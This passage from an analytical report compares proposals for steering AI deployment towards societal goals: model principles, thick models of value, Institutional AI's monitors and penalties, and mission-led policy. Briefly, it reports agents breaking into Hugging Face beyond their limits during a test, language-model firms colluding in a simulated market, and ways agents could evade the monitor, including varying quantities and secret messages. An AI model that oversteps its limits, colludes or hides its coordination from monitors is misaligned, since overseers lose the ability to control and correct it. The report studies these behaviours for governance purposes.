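By the time a regulator has good evidence about a feed's effect, turning the feed off may no longer undo it. The lasting effect of X's algorithm on some users' political views may be a real example.

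The dilemma doesn't apply equally to every deployment. In San Francisco, the effects of a stalled fleet became clear in a single evening. Amsterdam found bias in the first version of its model before the model had affected any applicants, and stopped the pilot after a few months. In both places the harm appeared quickly and somebody was counting it. Loss of trust, or a slow change in who applies for benefits, is harder to notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such consequences as "diffuse and systemic" and says they probably can't be characterised with high confidence. It still includes them in its research agenda, and notes that assessing them is the most direct way to study AI's emerging effects.

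If deployment has received less research mainly because its effects appear late, that research should catch up as AI spreads. There is little sign of this yet in the ethics papers, whose share of AI conference papers barely changed between 2020 and 2025. However, six years may be too short to see a change, and economists or lawyers may be doing more of this research outside AI conferences.

### Separate research communities

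Where people publish also affects what they study. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language technology, while about a third of ethics papers appeared at three small conferences on ethics and society. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authoring collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two groups, so the link depends on a few people.

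The two fields overlap more than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, about half had used terms from both fields. Counting co-authorships also leaves out people who read each other's work without writing together.

Roytburg and Miller report that many ethics researchers think speculation about future catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Many engineers, they write, think ethics researchers ask for things such as "justice" without explaining what anyone should change in a system. The engineers' complaint partly reflects how hard it is to specify societal goals. It is also sometimes unfair, because some requirements are specific, such as California's 30-second rule for robotaxi hotlines. But a programmer can't carry out that rule alone, because the company has to hire people to answer the phone.

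Separate communities probably sustain an imbalance more than they cause it. A student who learns to improve benchmark scores will tend to join a group that does the same, and later to review papers by others who do. This is plausible, but a map of co-authors can't show why anyone chose a topic. A trial that paid some safety groups to hire a health economist or a former caseworker, then compared their publications with those of other safety groups, would be a better test.

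### The argument that models must come first

Some researchers would defend the imbalance. In *AI safety*, an early count of papers in the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found strong growth in ethics but hardly any work on AI policy before 2018, and they complained of a "severe lack" of concrete policies. Yet they called value alignment, the task of giving AI systems goals that match people's, the most important subject in the long term. They argued that machines more capable than people would have no incentive to do harm if they shared people's goals, and that safety would be hard to guarantee without those shared goals.

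Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made the argument more bluntly in a 2023 interview that Silva and Oduro quote. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter".

The first argument is that rules about deployment depend on models that follow them. A city can limit a fleet to 200 cars, and a contract can forbid certain uses of a model, but both work only if the AI stays within those limits. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 did not stay within theirs. As such systems become more capable, rules about deployment become less useful unless the models follow them.

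Tegmark's argument is about the scale of the harm, and it is also hard to dismiss. Extinction would be far worse than a slow welfare office or a blocked fire engine. But people can accept both arguments without concluding that work on deployment should wait. Nobody knows how long it will take to align very capable systems. Companies and agencies are already using less capable ones, and aligning a future superintelligence would not fix problems with their deployment, such as Waymo's queue in December 2025.

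Size alone also doesn't settle where the next researcher should go. Suppose each extra person on a problem achieves less than the one before, so that

value of one more researcher = importance of the problem / number already working on it

If model alignment is 20 times as important as deployment but has 50 times as many people working on it, the next researcher does two and a half times as much good on deployment. If alignment is 1,000 times as important, as someone who takes extinction seriously may well think, the same researcher does 20 times as much good on alignment. Dividing importance by the number of people is crude, and the figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how neglected each problem is as well as on how much is at stake. Delaney and colleagues make a related point when they advise funders not to duplicate what companies will do anyway and to back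 different approaches.

Whether models are aligned also depends on the incentives for deploying them. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies racing to sell AI may weaken safeguards that reduce profit. If so, a developer could know how to align a model and still release it too early because a competitor was about to release one. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would then have good reason to study the rules and incentives under which companies deploy AI.

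## Proposals for steering deployment towards societal goals

People who want AI to serve societal goals can try to change the models, the institutions that use them, the rules for groups of agents, or what governments buy and fund. Researchers and think tanks have made detailed proposals for each, but few of these proposals are supported by evidence from real deployments.

### Societal goals in a model's principles

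Developers already publish principles for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer could add societal goals to such a document, for instance by telling the model to consider people outside the conversation. The change would affect every organisation that uses the model and would not require a new law.

The public can help write these principles. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Klingefjord and colleagues called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked both which response they preferred and what they would pay attention to when choosing one. Some participants who at first wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible against abortion decided on reflection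 that the girl should be able to consult trusted mentors.

Participants then compared pairs of these values and judged whether someone would become wiser by following one instead of the other. The researchers combined the judgements into a graph, which an algorithm can use to find the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

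That is a lot of agreement for an exercise that included abortion. But the figure measures what people thought of the exercise, not whether a model would follow the chosen values or whether anyone would be better off. Turning the values into a model's answers is a separate step. Klingefjord also co-wrote the paper that reports the result. People's judgements could still form a cycle, as the three departments' votes on job centres did, and the winner would then depend on the algorithm.

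Even popular principles can be too vague to use. Edelman and colleagues mention another public exercise that produced the principle "The AI should be fun". They also imagine a student asking for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas and let the student write the answers.

Better wording would help with the exam but not with effects that a model can't observe from a single conversation. These include:

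- how many other people are making the same request, as with the tenants' complaints to the housing tribunal
- what other AI systems are doing, such as the other Waymo cars waiting for the same remote assistants
- who is missing, such as a claimant who gave up on an app and never came back
- what happens later, for example whether someone who found a job still has it after a year

A developer can observe more than its model can. It could count requests across many conversations, notice a flood of complaints to one tribunal, and revise the principles or give the model more information. Some harm to society is visible in a single conversation, as when a user asks for 10,000 public comments under invented names, and principles should work fairly well in those cases.

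But the developer doesn't run the tribunal and has no obvious right to decide which tenants should wait. It may also lack the information to make such decisions. Anthropic, for example, can't read the defence department's prompts. Societal goals in a model's principles are therefore most useful against harms that nearly everyone recognises and a model can detect while it works.

### Richer descriptions of what people value

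Edelman and colleagues propose "full-stack alignment", or redesigning AI systems and institutions together so that both serve what people value. They argue that what users value gets lost in the measures that companies and investors use. For example, someone wants meaningful connection with friends, but a feed measures engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. A better feed may not last long if the company still needs the revenue.

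They blame this partly on how institutions record values. A list of preferences shows that someone kept scrolling at midnight, but not whether they did so out of interest, loneliness or addiction. A slogan such as "Family Values" may express a considered view about child welfare or just political allegiance.

Their alternative is a "thick" model of value, which includes the reasons behind a value and the situations where it applies. They describe four tests that such a model can use to separate values from other things people say or do:

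1. **Subject:** The value is part of living well, not just a means to something else. "Acquiring wealth" would fail this test.
2. **Practice:** It comes from real situations or from rules that a community accepts, so a passing trend doesn't count.
3. **Fitness:** It remains useful from different points of view, as honesty usually does.
4. **Improvement:** It corrects or explains an earlier value. Respect for the other person, for example, can explain when to put honesty before tact.

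Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he wants to be healthy. If the assistant has only that phrase to go on, it might try to maximise his life expectancy. A thick description could record that he wants to enjoy physical activity and have energy for his children, and that he would give up evening training if the training made him miss their bedtime.

### Paying for better lives

One of the paper's applications is a "market intermediary", an AI-enabled organisation that negotiates with companies on behalf of thousands of consumers. It pays companies according to how much their products improve consumers' lives, judged by the consumers' own values.

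In this invented example, 10,000 people each pay $20 a month for an AI companion. The company can offer an engaging version that keeps people talking to it, or a restrained version that encourages them to see friends. An intermediary collects the same fees and pays the company $8 per member, plus $18 for each member whose life has improved.

| | Engaging version | Restrained version |
|---|---|---|
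| Customers who keep an ordinary subscription | 90% | 80% |
| Company's monthly income from subscriptions | $180,000 | $160,000 |
| Members whose lives improve | 30% | 60% |
| Company's monthly income from the intermediary | $134,000 | $188,000 |

The company earns more from the engaging version under ordinary subscriptions, but more from the restrained version under the contract. The thick descriptions determine what counts as an improvement. If a member had said she wanted friends who would ring her when they were in trouble, the intermediary would ask her six months later whether they did, and would ignore how many hours she had spent talking to the companion.

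The company could try to recruit people whose lives were already improving, or train the companion to tell members how well they were doing. The intermediary could check for selective recruitment by giving some members the product later and comparing the two groups. The intermediary would need watching too, because if it kept the fees it didn't pay out, it would profit from finding that few members had benefited. It would earn $66,000 from the engaging version but only $12,000 from the restrained one, so it should return the surplus to its members.

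A more basic objection is about who decides what counts as a value. A religious woman may oppose abortion because the Bible, as she reads it, forbids it, and may not accept "consulting trusted mentors" as a better description of her view. Edelman and colleagues reply that thick models are like a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not the opinion in it. The comparison is too generous, because thick models don't count slogans or means to an end as values, while a grammar allows sentences that express either. Letting people correct or refuse the description of their own values would answer much of the objection. Richer descriptions also don't settle who has the final say, which was what Anthropic and the defence department disagreed about.

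Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Their open questions include how to measure flourishing and how to make those measurements resist manipulation. The intermediary can't work without answers to both.

### Rules and penalties for groups of agents

*Institutional AI* relies much less on anyone's values. It assumes that capable agents may ignore their principles when these get in the way, so it tries to make good behaviour the most profitable choice. The framework has four main parts:

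- The **governance graph** is a map of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and of the permitted moves between them. It includes ways back to good standing.
- The **manifest** is a public file of rules that a computer can read. Each rule specifies whom it covers, what they must or mustn't do, when it applies, and what happens if they break it.
- The **oracle** is a monitor that compares the agents' visible actions with the rules.
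- The **controller** imposes the penalties that the manifest allows and records them in a permanent log.

A penalty deters an agent that cares only about profit if:

chance of the penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

In the kettle example, expected damages cancelled the shops' gain from high prices in the same way.

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tests the framework in a simulated market. It builds on the 2024 experiment, by Lin and colleagues, in which firms came to specialise in different products. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products and choose how much of each to produce. The more they make, the lower the price. In Lin and colleagues' version:

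price = 100 − total quantity / 2

Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800.

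The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. They compared a market without rules, one where the prompt forbade collusion, and one with the full system of monitoring and penalties. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could rise to all of it. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market, compared with normal competition.

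| Result of 90 runs each | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the average score for all six pairings. The ban in the prompt had little effect, and the score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini was higher with the ban than without it. The ban's weak effect doesn't count against the proposal to put societal goals in a model's principles, because developers train models on their constitutions, whereas the researchers here only added text to the prompt.

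The controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty, so the agents didn't just learn the rules and obey them. A real market with that many violations would need someone to hear appeals, especially if the oracle sometimes flagged ordinary specialisation as collusion.

It's also unclear how much customers gained. The firms' profits fell by 16%, but the researchers attribute this partly to fines and partly to less collusion. And the score measures only how the firms divide production, not what customers pay. Suppose, using Lin and colleagues' numbers, that each firm makes 30 units of both products. The price is again $70, and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would by competing. Yet the score would be 0, meaning no evidence of collusion. The oracle also flags firms whose quantities stay too similar, which might catch this, but the firms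 could avoid being flagged by varying their quantities a little.

The researchers recognise that fixed thresholds invite such gaming. They suggest attacking the rules to find loopholes, then publishing a corrected manifest. This is a good answer where outsiders can see the relevant actions, as with prices on a marketplace. It works less well if agents can hide what they do, and the framework paper itself warns that they may coordinate through secret messages.

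The framework's designers ran the test themselves, and it covers one market with two firms. Outside a simulation, somebody would also need the authority to fine the agents' owners. A marketplace could make its rules a condition of selling there, but two shops with their own websites have no reason to join. Someone would still have to set the marketplace's goal, and few societal goals are as easy to calculate as a competitive price.

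### Start with a public outcome

In mission-led policy, a government names an outcome, such as healthier children, and uses its money and rules to encourage AI that contributes to it. Jung (2025), in *The New Politics of AI*, a briefing for the British think tank IPPR, argues that governments have concentrated on speeding up AI or preventing its risks and have neglected its direction. Jung also makes the claim examined in the previous section, that aligning deployment has received less work than aligning models.

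Jung's main example is a mission to increase healthy life expectancy by ten years by 2035. The government would divide this into smaller targets, such as better childhood health, and identify the obstacles. It would then use grants, tax incentives, public purchasing, regulation and public computing infrastructure to attract companies to neglected areas. According to Jung, British health AI mostly serves diagnosis, treatment and efficiency, and little of it helps prevent illness. Software for prevention has few paying customers, unlike software that helps hospitals read scans faster.

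Jung wouldn't use missions everywhere. Existing regulators can handle AI in finance, for example. For AI companions, where nobody yet knows what society should want, he recommends slowing the rollout, trying prototypes with real users and adjusting the rules.

A government can also put the goal in its purchasing terms. Sanders (2024), in *The Three Levels of Public Interest AI*, suggests "term sheets" that begin with a measurable public goal, whether or not AI is involved, and only then set requirements for the technology. In his example of public benefits, the goal is that everyone who needs help finds out in under 20 minutes what they might qualify for and gets a decision within 24 hours.

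Sanders warns that software could meet both targets and still make the service cruder, less fair and more miserable for staff. For instance, a supplier could reject every application with a missing document at the 23rd hour. The agency could guard against this by also counting how many rejected people turn out to qualify, and by asking applicants and staff about the service. Most of these terms would specify what the AI has to achieve, whereas the limits in Anthropic's contract with the defence department specify what the buyer can't do with it.

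### AI as a tool or as the mission

In *Prioritising AI*, written for the British campaign group Connected by Data before Jung's briefing, Tennison argues that governments shouldn't have an AI mission at all, because AI is a possible means to an end and hard public problems need several kinds of action at once. She wants the people in charge of each existing mission to treat AI as one of their tools, instead of having a central "AI Mission Control" choose the priorities.

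Jung mostly agrees. His missions concern health or the energy transition, and he writes that better AI alone often won't achieve them. But he also recommends funding competitions that require AI-driven solutions. Tennison's objection applies to these competitions. If local children are overweight because they have nowhere safe to play, such a competition could pay for a nutrition app but not a playground. A competition open to any solution would avoid this, though officials who know little about AI might then overlook a good use of it. To prevent that, Tennison suggests including technologists in the teams that run each mission.

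The evidence for missions comes from other fields. Jung credits the US Inflation Reduction Act with a boom in clean-energy manufacturing, but thinks it had unclear targets and relied too heavily on tax credits. He says a British fund for industrial research coordinated companies and universities well, but was small and short-lived. The Apollo programme reached the moon after the United States gave NASA 0.7% of GDP in the 1960s. It was also clear when Apollo had succeeded, which is rarely true of social policy.

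Jung's own target of ten more years of healthy life by 2035 shows the difficulty. Meeting it would mean gaining about a year every year, in countries where he says progress has stalled. If people gained only two years, the government would struggle to work out how much AI had contributed. His alternative goal of reducing childhood obesity by 25% is easier to check. Another of his missions, a "fact-checked and trusted" online information system by 2030, would raise the same disputes over political content as the Digital Services Act.

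### Pilots in Boston, New York and San José

American cities have begun trying out AI for public purposes. *Making AI Work for the Public* (Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia, 2025), a report from the think tank New America, describes three pilots by RethinkAI, a coalition of researchers and civic organisations.

Residents of Boston's Dorchester district thought the city misunderstood their neighbourhood, and they disliked depending on the city for data. RethinkAI and a local group built On the Porch, a chatbot that draws on emergency calls, service requests, traffic violations, planning documents and transcripts of local meetings. Residents can ask what is happening nearby and discuss their concerns. They now have access to the same data as the city, although the city can still ignore what they conclude from it.

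In New York, the pilot helps CitizensNYC, which makes small grants to community projects. RethinkAI is building a tool that compares new applications with more than 5,000 past ones and with the city's public data. If a group asks for money to prepare for floods, staff can look up the flood risk on its streets and find similar requests from elsewhere. This could reveal needs that many neighbourhoods share, but only among groups that apply for grants.

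San José's pilot is the closest to a mission. The city wants to reduce homelessness, and its staff built a tool that predicts when evictions are likely so that the city can act earlier. RethinkAI is helping the city explore a regional coalition, since homelessness extends beyond its borders. If the city uses the predictions to offer help, as de Zwart suggested for Amsterdam, a false alarm should do little harm, but a family the tool misses could still lose its home.

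Kleiman and colleagues report no measured outcomes for any of the three pilots. San José could compare evictions among households that received early help with evictions among similar households that didn't. Without outcome data, the pilots show that cities and community groups can build such tools, but not that the tools improve people's lives.

The report also warns that a successful tool can make a service worse if the city hasn't planned for the extra demand. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot makes it so easy to request bulky waste collection that requests surge, but the number of crews stays the same, so residents wait longer. Kleiman and colleagues recommend predicting the increase and moving staff and money before the launch, preparation that the housing tribunal also needed.

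Cities may lack the skills or bargaining power to set such conditions alone. Several officials told Kleiman and colleagues that they didn't have the staff or infrastructure for ambitious projects. More than 800 public agencies have joined the GovAI Coalition, which gives them shared principles for dealing with AI suppliers. A supplier would find it harder to refuse terms shared by hundreds of customers than those of one small city.

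### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who must act | What they measure | Who can stop a deployment | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal goals in model principles | Developers, with the public if invited | Whether the model's answers follow the principles | The developer, while it controls access to the model | 89% of participants called one public process fair, but it didn't test effects on society |
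| Full-stack alignment | Developers, companies, consumer groups and governments | Whether people's lives improve by their own values | An intermediary can withhold payment, but only a regulator could order a company to stop | Mostly theory, with few implementations |
| Institutional AI | Whoever runs the market or platform where the agents operate | Visible breaches of published rules | The controller, by suspending an agent | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs in one simulated market |
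| Mission-led policy | Governments, public agencies and their suppliers | A public outcome, such as childhood obesity | The agency that buys or funds the AI, or a regulator for private uses | Mixed results from missions outside AI, and three city pilots with no reported outcomes |
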